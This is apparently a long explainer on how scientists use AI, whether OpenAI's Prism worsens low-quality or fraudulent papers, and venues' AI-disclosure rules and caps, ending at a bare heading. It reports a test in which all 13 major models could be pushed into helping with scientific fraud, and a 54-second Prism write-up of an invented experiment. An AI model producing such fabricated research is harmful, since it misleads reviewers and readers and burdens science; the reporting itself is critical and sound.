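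Both usage samples are better defined than the one from January. Codreanu and colleagues started with interactions that an earlier Google study had collected from the company's chatbot, AI search mode and developer service, as Axios' *Google* (2026) describes. They removed interactions that weren't for work or were for education, kept the occupations that include most researchers, and then filtered again for science, because many people in those occupations don't do research. These filters deal directly with the problem of students and hobbyists, which Liao, Shan and Chatterji avoided by studying people they knew to be academic scientists.

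Those scientists sent about 319 scientific messages each in 34 days, or 66 a week. The January figure was 6.5 a week, but the difference doesn't show that use grew tenfold, because the new count includes simpler messages and work in Codex, and covers scientists who had applied for more access to ChatGPT.

### What Google found

Nearly half of the surveyed scientists used AI every day. Those who reported a net time saving saved an average of seven hours, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026), so the average for all 637 scientists would be lower. Most of the saved time went back into research.

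Codreanu told Hall that 89% of the scientists who saved time spent more than a tenth of that time checking the AI, and 46% spent more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours a week, a quarter is an hour and 45 minutes.

About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. And 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as running experiments or collecting data. If a lab can test ten ideas a year and AI raises the number it comes up with from ten to twenty, it still tests ten. Those ten may be better, but only if the lab can tell which ideas are the most promising.

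A longer backlog could also just mean more bad ideas. Codreanu told Gamble (2026, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*) that the study hadn't looked at the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspected many were worth considering. About half the scientists said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, though most thought it broadened research agendas. Physics World reported a similar concern from Evans and colleagues, who think AI draws research toward areas that already have plenty of data and away from new topics.

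Google sells Gemini, and DeepMind makes specialized scientific models such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, so the finding that chatbots and specialized models complement each other serves Google's commercial interests. The three researchers who led the study all work for Google or DeepMind. The results on backlogs and safer projects are easier to trust because they are less flattering to Google, the sponsor. The online panels are a weakness because, as Hall notes, they may have attracted too many frequent AI users.

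### What OpenAI found

Reading and learning made up 27.7% of the average scientist's messages, and writing and communication made up 26.9%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026). Only 0.4% were requests for the AI to carry out research from start to finish. So by late 2026, these scientists were still using AI mostly for the kind of work Prism was meant for, while OpenAI was closing it.

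Scientists followed up about a third of their requests by asking for clarification, checks or changes. For writing, the share was 38%, the highest of any activity, according to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026). These figures underestimate how much scientists checked, because they miss anyone who read the answer carefully and fixed it by hand. In the survey, the most common difficulty was the time needed to check and correct answers, named by 45.4% of respondents.

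The study also reports that 68% of the scientists used ChatGPT to explore or refine research ideas, counting anyone who sent at least three such messages in the whole period. In about 23% of the messages about ideas, the scientist asked the AI to come up with research questions. In most of the others, the scientist wanted help with a question or idea they already had. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026) reports that Elisabeth Bik, a research integrity consultant, worried that scientists who get their ideas from AI will crowd into the same popular topics. Liao said it was still unknown how many of the AI's ideas end up in papers.

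The estimated benefit varied a lot by task. The scientists thought that without AI, writing research software would take 2.83 times as long, but administration only 1.35 times as long. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville doubted these estimates. According to 许's summary of a *Nature* report, he told the journal that people are bad at judging their own productivity and that AI enthusiasts are even worse at it.

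The overall figure of 1.9 is compatible with Google's seven hours. A scientist who does eight hours of AI-assisted work a week would need about 15 hours to do the same work without AI, so AI would save about seven hours. But both figures are self-reported, so they could both be too high for the same reason.

OpenAI gave the most prominence to the finding that 98% of the surveyed scientists expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. They were asked to imagine an important discovery that would take ten years without AI and to estimate how long it would take with it. About half answered four to seven years, and 22% expected it within three. Mathematicians were the most optimistic, with 31% expecting it within three years, compared with 10% of engineers. However, the 250 answers were spread over seven fields, so the percentage for each field is based on only about 36 people on average.

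The answers are hopes about the future, and the most common reason people gave for them was that research tasks would get done faster. But speeding up some tasks shortens only part of a project. If a project takes six months at a desk and six months in the lab, and AI makes the desk work 1.9 times as fast, the desk work takes a little over three months and the whole project still takes more than nine.

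All three authors have ties to OpenAI. Shan works there, Liao is a paid contractor, and Chatterji divides his time between OpenAI and Duke University. OpenAI published its summary of the study the same day it announced a large expansion of the free program. OpenAI used automated tools to sort the messages and did not let the researchers read them. This protected the scientists' unpublished work but prevented anyone from checking the sorting by hand, a limitation critics raised with *Nature*.

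The choice of participants is the biggest problem. The scientists had applied for free access to ChatGPT and then volunteered for a survey about AI, so few would have been skeptics. In June 2024, the Max Planck and Fraunhofer societies, two large German research organizations, took a better approach by inviting every employee to answer questions about AI. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition (2025) describes the 6,215 complete answers from researchers as broadly representative of the two organizations.

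Anthropic published its own study, *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), on November 5, the day before the date on OpenAI's paper. The study analyzed about 207,000 research sessions with Anthropic's model Claude. According to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), scientists used Claude most for tasks it already did well and less for the problems they considered hardest. This fits OpenAI's finding that reading and writing are the most common uses.

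Researchers outside these programs seem less enthusiastic. In the 2025 survey that Aiken et al. cite, only 22% of US respondents thought AI would improve the quality of their work. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's 98%, because someone can expect AI to speed up a field without expecting it to improve the quality of their work.

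## Whether Prism adds to a flood of poor papers

When AI saves an author time, it can make more work for the editors and reviewers who have to read the extra papers. Critics raised this problem as soon as OpenAI launched Prism. Edwards (2026) reported in the Ars Technica article *New OpenAI tool renews fears that "AI slop" will overwhelm scientific research* that researchers expected Prism to worsen the flood of low-quality papers already straining journals. "AI slop" is the critics' term for low-quality text that people produce in bulk with AI. Edwards wrote that such text was getting easier to produce, while the capacity to evaluate it had not kept up.

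Glyn Moody was more worried about fraud. In Techdirt's *OpenAI’s New Scientific Writing And Collaboration Workspace ‘Prism’ Raises Fears*, he described paper mills, businesses that sell fake papers to scientists who want more publications. Fakes written by AI have often been easy to recognize because they lack polish. Moody expected Prism to add that polish, and thought its literature search, equation tools and whiteboard conversion would make convincing fakes much easier to create.

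The critics claimed that Prism would lead to more papers, that the papers would be worse, and that some would describe research nobody did. Each claim needs its own evidence, because the number of papers could double without any loss of quality, and a few hundred papers about invented research could do serious harm without noticeably changing the total.

Kevin Weil told reporters at the press briefing that OpenAI was aware of concerns about "volume, quality, and trust in the scientific community", and that scientists were still responsible for checking their references. He told MIT Technology Review that he wanted to see "10,000 advances in science" that might otherwise have come later or not at all. This doesn't really answer the critics, who were worried about authors who don't check. Reviewers then have to spend time looking for mistakes that those authors saved time by not looking for.

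### An invented experiment in 54 seconds

Within weeks of the launch, Raphael Wimmer, who studies human–computer interaction at the University of Regensburg in Germany, used Prism to produce, in 54 seconds, a write-up of an experiment he had never performed. "Clogging the scientific publishing pipeline has never been easier," he wrote on Bluesky. Elizabeth Gibney opened a *Nature* article on AI slop with the test, and *Flooded Zones Part 1* (Rosenthal, 2026) quotes her account.

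The test shows that Prism would write up a nonexistent experiment with almost no effort from the author. This matters more for fraud than for honest research, where the lab work takes as long as before. For someone who invents a study, writing is nearly the whole job, so Prism removes most of the work by doing it in a minute.

The critic's demonstration doesn't show that the paper would have fooled anyone. The 54 seconds cover only the writing, and a paper that looks finished can still fail review when a reviewer asks for the raw data. A single demonstration also can't show how often people do this in earnest.

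The problem isn't specific to Prism. Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* describes a test of 13 language models with requests that ranged from honest curiosity to blatant fraud. Users could get help with fraud or junk science from all the major models. Anthropic's Claude models were the most resistant to repeated requests, while xAI's Grok and early versions of OpenAI's GPT did worst. Alexander Alemi, who came up with the project with the physicist Paul Ginsparg, works at Anthropic, though he took part in a personal capacity. His employer is a reason for some caution about the ranking, but not about the main result, which favors no company.

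Fraud was also common before Prism. Moody cites an estimate of more than 100,000 fake biomedical papers in 2023, only some of them written with AI.

### More papers

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, measured how much more scientists write once they start using AI. The study appeared in *Science* and covers 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (for biology) and SSRN (mainly for the social sciences). It worked like this:

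1. The researchers took abstracts from before 2023, had GPT-3.5 rewrite them, and recorded how the choice of words changed.
2. They used those differences to flag later abstracts that a model had probably helped to write.
3. They counted an author as an AI user from the month of their first flagged paper.
4. They compared each user's output before and after that month with the output of similar authors who had no flagged papers.

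After adoption, output rose by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN. The researchers excluded the core AI fields, which were already growing quickly. The increase persisted when they changed the detection method or threshold.

Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove AI caused the increase. One difficulty is that an author can be flagged as an "AI user" only by posting a paper, so people tend to be flagged when they are productive. A postdoc who finishes three projects in one year has three chances to be flagged, and would have posted more papers that year with or without a chatbot.

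The increase was largest for authors who probably had to write in a second language, which the researchers guessed from names and institutions. On bioRxiv, output rose by 89.3% for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions. For authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries, the increase ranged from 23.7% on arXiv to 46.2% on SSRN.

This is the best argument for tools like Prism, and both Edwards and Moody accept it. A chemist in Osaka who used to spend weeks on the English of each paper can now spend that time on chemistry. But we can't tell from a count of preprints how many of the extra papers contain good work that used to get stuck at the writing stage, and how many are thin papers that weren't worth the effort of writing before.

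Hao, Xu, Li and Evans report a much larger figure in *Nature*, based on 41 million papers published between 1980 and 2025. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who didn't and received five times as many citations, according to a summary that Techdirt quotes. This compares AI users with non-users, whereas Kusumegi and colleagues also compared authors with their own earlier output. Scientists with big labs and generous funding may be more likely both to use AI and to publish a lot, which would explain part of the gap. The *Nature* study also counted AI of any kind, and for most of those 45 years no chatbot could write a paper. It is therefore weak evidence about a writing tool.

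Submissions to machine-learning conferences have grown rapidly. ICLR received 7,243 for 2024 and about 19,000 for 2026. ICML, one of the largest conferences, received more than 24,000 for 2026. Much of this growth probably came from new researchers and new money entering a booming field.

Pangram, which sells software for detecting AI text, scanned the ICLR 2026 submissions. It classified 61% as mostly human-written and 9%, about 1,700 papers, as more than half AI text. Submissions had grown by almost 12,000 in two years, so even if none of those 1,700 papers would have existed without AI, they would account for only about a seventh of the growth. AI may explain more of it indirectly, for example by writing the code for experiments that people then describe in their own words.

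Pangram also classified 21% of the conference's reviews as fully AI-generated, so some reviewers were apparently using AI to handle their workload, as authors were.

*Organization Science*, a management journal, is a better test because its field has no comparable boom. Rosenthal quotes an analysis by Claudine Gartenberg and colleagues, who also used Pangram's detector. After ChatGPT came out, total submissions rose by 42% while the number with little or no AI text fell, so all of the net growth was in papers with more AI text. By February 2026, most submissions used AI in their writing to some degree. Some of these authors used AI to write papers they would have submitted anyway, but that can't explain why the total grew. Gartenberg and colleagues mention other possible reasons for the growth, such as the journal's reputation, but consider AI the main one.

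### Whether the papers are worse

Quality is harder to measure. Kusumegi and colleagues looked at whether complicated prose still goes with good research. They used the Flesch Reading Ease score, which is

$$206.835 - 1.015 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

A high score means the text is easy to read. "The treatment worked quite well" scores about 100. "The treatment demonstrated considerable effectiveness" scores about −69, although it has the same number of words and means nearly the same thing.

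As a rough measure of quality, the researchers checked whether each preprint posted since the start of 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. Preprints with more complex prose were more likely to have appeared in one if they were written without AI, but less likely if they were written with it. Reviewers' scores for the ICLR 2024 submissions showed the same pattern.

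Kusumegi and colleagues think that complex, precise prose used to take effort and a good command of the subject, so it was a rough sign of careful work. A model can now produce such prose for any paper, including a weak one. The reversal is in how complexity relates to success within each group. It doesn't show that the average AI-assisted paper was worse than the average paper written without AI, so Edwards's summary that AI-assisted papers did worse in peer review goes further than the evidence. Some reviewers may also have recognized AI prose and marked papers down for it.

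The loss of this signal is still a problem for anyone who has to sort papers quickly. Ginsparg, who co-founded arXiv and co-wrote the *Science* study, told Gibney that you often can't recognize AI slop from the abstract or even by skimming the full text. arXiv's volunteer moderators used to judge papers partly by how well they engaged with earlier work, but this no longer helps much. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will rely more on famous names and institutions, which would hurt many of the second-language authors who gained most from AI.

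The writing may also be getting worse. At *Organization Science*, the readability of manuscripts changed little between 2013 and late 2022 and then fell sharply, and manuscripts with more AI text were harder to read. In *Large language models reshape the language of science*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) analyzed 21.36 million abstracts from 2020 to 2024. They found that vocabulary became sharply more complex in 2024, while sentence structure became simpler. The shift was larger among scholars in non-native English contexts. They suggest that AI is helping more people publish in English while making the results harder for the public to follow.

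Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, are less worried. They analyzed the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 and looked for trends that changed after 2022. Of 14,484 common words, 796 became significantly more frequent, including "underscore" and "establish", and 199 became rarer, including "good" and "happen". "Delve" peaked in 2024 and then dropped. Most broader measures, such as the variety of words and the number of tables and figures, followed their earlier trends.

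They also found that papers contain more scientific terms every year, and take this as a sign that AI hasn't diluted science with slop. This is the weakest part of their argument, because slop tends to be full of scientific terms. A write-up of an invented experiment could score well on this measure. Averages over hundreds of thousands of papers can also hide a small share of terrible ones, and papers that journals rejected may not be in the data, even though editors had to deal with them. The study is good evidence that the typical paper hasn't changed much, but it can't show how many bad papers reviewers receive.

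There are also signs that AI is making some papers better. Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, writes in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) that many colleagues now run their drafts through a model before posting them, and that this sometimes catches serious mistakes. He compared papers from arXiv by whether a search turned up counterexamples to their claims:

| Result of the search | 656 papers from before August 2026 | 137 papers from August and September 2026 |
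|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.67% | 60.58% |
| Clear intent, but a gap in the literal statement | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Error with a simple repair | 30.49% | 16.06% |
| A central claim needs reworking | 5.95% | 1.46% |

The last row is based on 39 older papers and only two newer ones, so the rate for recent papers is very uncertain. The difference in the first row is more reliable. But authors who check a draft with a model remove the mistakes that models are good at finding, so a later search with a similar model would make the paper look better than it is. Removing those mistakes still improves the paper, and it uses the same technology that critics blame for slop. Prism offered this kind of check too, but it could improve a paper only if the author asked for it.

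### Whether research is getting narrower

Hao and colleagues also found that AI benefits individual scientists while research as a whole covers a narrower range of topics. Scientists who use AI tend to work on the same problems, and later studies build on one another less. The sociocultural anthropologist Lisa Messeri told *Science* that the findings should set off "loud alarm bells".

The other two large studies don't show chatbots making this worse. Bekkerman and colleagues drew random pairs of papers from each year and measured how much their words and scientific terms overlapped. Papers in mathematics and physics were about as varied in 2025 as in 2015. Computer science papers became steadily more uniform, but this trend began long before ChatGPT and has slowed slightly since 2021. The researchers attribute the trend to the field's concentration on deep learning and other popular areas.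 Papers in the health and life sciences overlapped much more after 2022, mostly because journals had added standard statements about licenses and each author's contribution. When the researchers removed 105 such phrases, most of the increase disappeared.

Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors who adopted AI were 11.9% more likely to cite books, and that the works they cited were slightly newer and slightly less famous. This suggests that they were reading more broadly.

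These results are compatible. The *Nature* study covers AI as a research method, which can affect the choice of topic. An author uses a LaTeX editor after choosing a topic, so the editor should have much less influence on what people study.

### How much of this is due to Prism

Almost all of the data on volume come from before January 27, 2026, when Prism came out:

| Data | Latest data | Finding |
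|---|---|---|
| Kusumegi and colleagues | June 2024 | AI users post 36–60% more preprints |
| ICLR 2026 submissions | September 2025 | About 19,000, up from 7,243 two years earlier |
| Bekkerman and colleagues | December 2025 | Faster growth in computer science and physics papers after 2022 |
| ICML 2026 submissions | January 2026 | More than 24,000 |
| *Organization Science* submissions | February 2026 | Up 42% since ChatGPT's release |

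ICML's deadline was in the last week of January, so hardly anyone can have written an entire submission in Prism. At most a few weeks of *Organization Science*'s submissions came after the launch, and most management scholars write in Word.

No one appears to have published a count of papers written in Prism. Anyone but OpenAI would find it hard to make one, because a LaTeX file is plain text and doesn't normally show which editor the author used. Detectors such as Pangram estimate whether a model wrote the text, but they can't distinguish Prism from ChatGPT or another tool.

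If submissions sped up more after January 2026 in LaTeX-heavy fields than in fields that use Word, that would not show that Prism was responsible. Better models and coding agents spread during the same months, and computer scientists and physicists, who often use LaTeX, were probably among the first to use them.

Prism probably accounts for a small share of the flood, because it is for writing in LaTeX, which Mulvany (2026), in *OpenAI PRISM*, estimates is used for well under 35% of papers. Mulvany, who works for a scientific publisher, tried Prism on an old master's thesis and liked it. He didn't think it would start a flood, because one had already started, but he thought it might speed it up.

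Software that automates more of the work than Prism also existed already. Mulvany mentions data-to-paper, a project that had been around for a couple of years. In 2024, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced The AI Scientist, a system meant to do research autonomously, and critics on Hacker News called its papers garbage. Someone who wants to produce hundreds of fake papers would probably choose a system like these over a browser editor in which a person types each request. Prism is more convenient for someone who wants to write one or two weak papers, but that person could already paste text from ChatGPT into Overleaf.

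Others blame the way universities reward research. Rosenthal points out that science had predatory journals, which publish almost anything for a fee, and a reproducibility crisis long before ChatGPT. If scientists need a long list of publications to get a job, they will use whatever helps them write more. Harlev (2026) argues in *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees* that institutions should immediately decide which kinds of mathematical work they want to encourage now that AI can solve many research problems, announce their decision, and reward that work with jobs and publications.

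Incentives explain why people want more papers, but not the timing. Academics were already under pressure to publish before November 2022, yet AI-written submissions to *Organization Science* took off only after ChatGPT's release. The new factor was how little effort writing took. Rosenthal compares the situation to a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker overwhelms a website with requests that take less effort to send than to answer. A weak paper can now take an afternoon to write, but two or three reviewers still need several hours each to judge it. If the incentives changed, fewer people would want to submit such papers. Penalizing careless papers, as arXiv and some conferences now do, would put part of the burden back on authors.

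### When the papers are good but there are too many

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that they came from an unreleased internal model and that nearly every paper resulted from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts contain results on 372 of them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model solved 63% of those 372 completely and special cases of another 27%.

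Many of these papers are very good. One 199-page paper proves that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros are closely tied to the spacing of the prime numbers, has no zeros in a region where nobody had been able to rule them out. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens wrote that he had thought of such a result as "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer was stunned to find one of his favorite techniques in the solutions to two seemingly unrelated problems.

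OpenAI provided computer-checked Lean proofs for 300 of the main results. According to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), these proofs cover about 42% of the manuscripts. By October 8, OpenAI had withdrawn three papers over a sign error and revised more than a dozen others. Leech and colleagues note that repairs are normal in mathematics at this level.

A Lean proof saves readers from checking every step, but they still have to work out what the proof means and how to use it. If an expert needed only a week per manuscript, all 722 would take almost 14 years of full-time work. Some of the papers also depend on others in the release, such as a 62-page proof, which relies on two of them, that no algorithm can decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) quotes a *Scientific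 American* report's prediction that mathematicians would need months to understand the results and find out how many contain new ideas.

DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, call the release "industrial pollution" of mathematics. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticizing and reusing its proof, and that formal correctness isn't enough. This takes attention, which is limited. They think hundreds of dense papers that nobody has digested will use up that attention and make the important ones harder to find.

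Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, takes nearly the opposite view. The Association for Human Mathematics had condemned the release, saying "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson compared this to G. H. Hardy asking Ramanujan who had requested his strange new identities. He expects mathematicians to do many new things with the ideas in the papers once they understand them, and he agrees with DeMillo and Lipton that human understanding should stay central.

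DeMillo and Lipton are right that attention is scarce, but "pollution" is too strong a word for papers that people can ignore. OpenAI put the manuscripts in a public repository, so mathematicians can start with the most important ones and leave the rest for later. But a journal editor has to deal with a weak submission, even if only to reject it.

Mathematicians can also check results in Lean, but no program can tell from a PDF whether an experiment like Wimmer's took place. A journal that wants to know has to ask for the data and other records, and even those can be fake.

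## Rules for submitting a paper written with AI

An author who drafted a paper in Prism can post it on arXiv and submit it to the main machine-learning conferences and large journals. These venues allow writing with AI but hold the human authors responsible for every sentence. Their rules differ on where to disclose the model's help, what help is too minor to disclose, and how many papers one person may submit.

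### arXiv

arXiv requires authors to report any significant use of text-generating AI in the paper, following the standards of their field. It doesn't define "significant" or list exemptions. A spelling check probably needs no mention, but a drafted section does. A model can't be an author. Each person who signs takes full responsibility for the whole paper, including a co-author who never opened Prism.

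Since October 1, 2026, arXiv has limited each submitter to two new papers per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Moderators previously limited unusually prolific submitters case by case.

The cap applies only to the person who submits the paper, according to Avasthi (2026), who opposes it. Two co-authors with four finished papers can therefore post them all in one month by submitting two each. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to do this, and wondered whether new versions of old papers would count. They don't, because the cap covers new submissions, but replacements have a separate limit of one a week after the fifth version. Rejected papers count toward the cap,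 but not papers that the submitter withdraws before arXiv announces them.

arXiv still received a record 42,152 submissions in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4% more than in September, but October is a day longer, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%. One month is too short to show whether the cap works.

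Two earlier rules can keep a paper off arXiv. Under a rule arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* (2025), computer scientists can post a review article or position paper only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted it. The rule applies to a survey that grew out of a paper's related-work section, but not to the section itself. Since January 21, 2026, first-time submitters have also needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field. An email address from a reputable institution used to be enough, Library Learning Space (2026) reported.

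The heaviest penalty is a one-year ban from arXiv, which Thomas Dietterich, chair of its computer science section, announced in May 2026. It applies when a paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors didn't check a model's output, according to his statement, which FlowingData (2026) reproduced. After the year ends, arXiv will take the authors' papers only once a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted them. This requirement could be a greater setback than the ban, because Dietterich gave no end date and preprints are meant to share work before review. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, sounded more flexible when he told CERN Courier that authors can ask for reinstatement and that the conditions depend on the reason for the suspension.

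### Machine-learning conferences

For its 2027 conference, which had a deadline of September 16, 2026, ICLR required every paper to include a section on AI use, which didn't count toward the page limit. Authors also had to answer questions about AI in the submission form. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires authors to disclose AI use for 12 tasks, such as proposing hypotheses, helping with proofs and interpreting results. It only recommends disclosure for 16 others, including drafting parts of the paper, making figures and editing for readability. A year earlier, ICLR had required authors to disclose any use of a language model.

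The lists have some odd results. Translation is on the required list, so an author who writes a section in Korean and has a model translate it must disclose this. An author who gives the model rough notes and has it write the section in English doesn't have to, although the model has done more of the writing. Code could fall under either list, because implementing a method is on the required list and editing software is on the recommended one. If Codex wrote the analysis behind a result, it is safer to treat disclosure as required.

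ICLR's policy has no separate clause on naming a model as an author. If a model produces a substantial falsehood, plagiarism or a misrepresentation, ICLR treats it as the authors' own ethics violation and may desk-reject the paper (reject it without review).

ICLR also limits each author to 20 papers. At most one of these can be a paper on which no author has the publications needed to serve as a reviewer. If anyone exceeds either limit, the organizers desk-reject papers at random until everyone is within the limit. Someone with two papers that lack a qualified reviewer can withdraw the weaker one before the deadline to avoid a random rejection. CVPR, the main computer-vision conference, has the same one-paper rule for 2027 and limits each author to 25 papers in total.

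STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, allows only five papers per author in 2027. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* cites the volume of submissions, but also says that a model can now make progress on an open problem for someone who doesn't understand it. A talk is of little use if the speaker can't answer basic questions, so STOC requires a video with each submission, tells reviewers who the authors are, and posts every submission publicly.

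ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for language technology conferences, limits how many papers it reviews based on how many reviewers are available. Since October 2026, its *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026) has required each paper to come with a qualified reviewer or chair, or enter a lottery for any spare capacity.

### Journals

In 2025, *Nature*, *Science* and Elsevier did not accept an AI model as an author, and none had a general cap on papers per author. Publishers revise these policies often, so authors should read the current version before submitting.

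- *Nature* asked authors to document the use of a language model in the methods section, or in another suitable place if the paper had none. They didn't have to declare AI-assisted copy-editing, which covered grammar, spelling, style and readability in text that people had written.
- *Science* asked authors to mention AI help in both the cover letter and the acknowledgments, and to give the full prompt and the tool's version in the methods section. Editors could decline a manuscript if the authors had used AI inappropriately.
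- Elsevier asked for a separate declaration at the end of the paper, before the references, with the name of the tool and the reason for using it. Basic checks of grammar, spelling and punctuation were exempt.

These exemptions don't cover a grammar fix that also changes a claim, for example by dropping the word "most". The author would do better to undo such an edit than to disclose it.

### A worked example

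Suppose the assistant proofread a manuscript, drew a diagram in TikZ from the authors' sketch and drafted the related-work section. This is what the authors would have to disclose:

| Use | arXiv | ICLR 2027 | *Nature* (2025 rules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | Probably not | Recommended | No |
| Diagram | If significant | Recommended | Ask the editor first |
| Related-work section | Yes | Recommended | Yes, in the methods section |

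None of the three uses is on ICLR's required list, but the paper still needs the section on AI use. The diagram is the hardest case at *Nature*, which banned most AI-generated images, including scientific diagrams but not flow charts or simple graphs. A TikZ drawing of boxes and arrows could count as a scientific diagram or a flow chart. Disclosure alone might not be enough, so the authors should ask the journal before they submit.

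A disclosure could read:

> We used OpenAI's Prism to proofread the text, draw Figure 1 from our own sketch and draft the related-work section. We used no generative AI for the hypotheses, methods, proofs, data or analysis. We compared the figure with our sketch, read every cited work and corrected the draft, and we take responsibility for the final content.

The second sentence has to be true. An author who hasn't read the cited works should read them before signing it.

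A submission to *Science* would need more detail, which Prism users may struggle to give because OpenAI didn't make clear which model Prism ran after its first weeks. Authors who don't know the model can give the dates they used Prism instead. They should also copy their prompts out of Prism before it closes.

### How venues enforce the rules

arXiv uses a detection algorithm to find suspect papers, and readers can file complaints about those it misses, Sigurðsson told CERN Courier. But a suspension requires stronger evidence than a suspicious score. The examples Dietterich gave in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* were fabricated references and leftover remarks from the model. One was an offer to make changes to a summary, and another was a note that the numbers in a table were only illustrative.

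Careless authors do leave this kind of evidence, so "unenforceable" is too strong. But the rule can't be enforced against someone who deletes the remarks and fills the table with invented numbers.

An honest author can also miss a leftover remark, especially in a LaTeX comment. arXiv asks for the LaTeX source and lets readers download it, so the comments become public, including notes between co-authors. This command searches the source files in the current folder for a few typical phrases and prints the line numbers:

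```
grep -niE "would you like|here is a|illustrative|real numbers" *.tex
```

It finds only those phrases, so someone should still read the comments and delete them from the copy that goes to arXiv.

Disclosure is much harder to enforce, because a paper with an AI-drafted section and no mention of AI may look normal. An experiment on reviewers suggests that many people ignore rules on AI use. ICML 2026 assigned some reviewers to a policy that banned language models and others to one that allowed limited help. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that in an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted using a model, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy reported at least one use that it didn't allow. Authors may behave differently, but they also have a reason to keep quiet about using AI if they expect reviewers to think less of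 a paper written with it.

### Why a detector's score is weak evidence

Even a fairly accurate detector of AI text wrongly flags many papers when most of the papers it scans follow the rules. Suppose a conference receives 10,000 papers, of which 500 have undisclosed AI-drafted sections. A detector that catches 90% of them flags 450. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,500, that adds 190 papers. Of the 640 flagged papers, 190, or about 30%, were flagged wrongly.

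A detector's score also doesn't show whether a paper needs a disclosure. An author who has Prism polish every paragraph could get a high score, though *Nature* doesn't require disclosure for that. If the author writes eight pages by hand and has the model draft one page of related work, the score could be low even though that page does need disclosure. arXiv's penalty depends on whether the authors checked the text, which a detector can't determine.

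A high score justifies a closer look at a paper, for example by checking its references. An accused author can respond with earlier drafts, notes and data, which is another reason to save dated copies of a Prism project.

### Whether the limits are unfair to newcomers

Avasthi argues that arXiv's submission cap penalizes legitimate researchers instead of paper mills. A paper mill can get around the cap by rotating submitters, but a lab that finishes three papers after two years of work has to wait, and so does a student posting thesis chapters. She would rather have software check whether a paper's claims match its data and code, and let well-documented work through quickly.

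In a statement quoted by Gault (2026) of the news site 404 Media, Dietterich answers that a relatively small share of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up too much of the volunteers' time, so good papers can wait days or weeks. But this supports Avasthi's point that arXiv should aim its limits at those authors. Her lab, though, can get around the cap by having a second member submit the third paper, while someone who works alone can't. The cap doesn't affect a newcomer with a first paper, for whom the endorsement rule is a bigger obstacle because they may not know any established author.

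ICLR's one-paper rule is aimed more directly at newcomers. In *Submission policies for ICLR 2027*, the organizers report that about 20% of the 2026 submissions had no qualified reviewer among their authors. They desk-rejected a quarter of these and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers by program committee members. Some were excellent, so ICLR still allows one such paper per author. About 40% of the papers in this group came from authors who submitted several of them, so the new rule would not have affected most of the group.

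The organizers admit that the rule also affects experienced scientists from other fields, and that newcomers may offer authorship to a qualified reviewer who did none of the work. They think doing nothing would be worse. Submissions kept growing despite the limits. STOC's organizers put ICLR's 2027 submissions at 60,000, three times as many as the year before.

ICLR also gave authors free feedback from a Google AI tool around the deadline, partly to help people without access to good models. The feedback may help newcomers write a better paper, though it doesn't let them submit a second one. *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) reports that at ICML, 31% of the responding authors with experimental results ran new experiments because of the tool's feedback.

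The objection is strongest against ACL Rolling Review, where a newcomer's only paper may go unreviewed because it lost a lottery. In May 2026, 38% of its roughly 17,000 submissions came from authors with no available publication record, so this could affect thousands of papers. ACL Rolling Review plans a mentorship system to train new reviewers, but that won't help someone with a finished paper now. A submission fee would instead keep out students who couldn't afford it, though unknown authors who could pay would still get in. A paper mill could add the fee to its price.

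## Prism, Overleaf and coding agents compared

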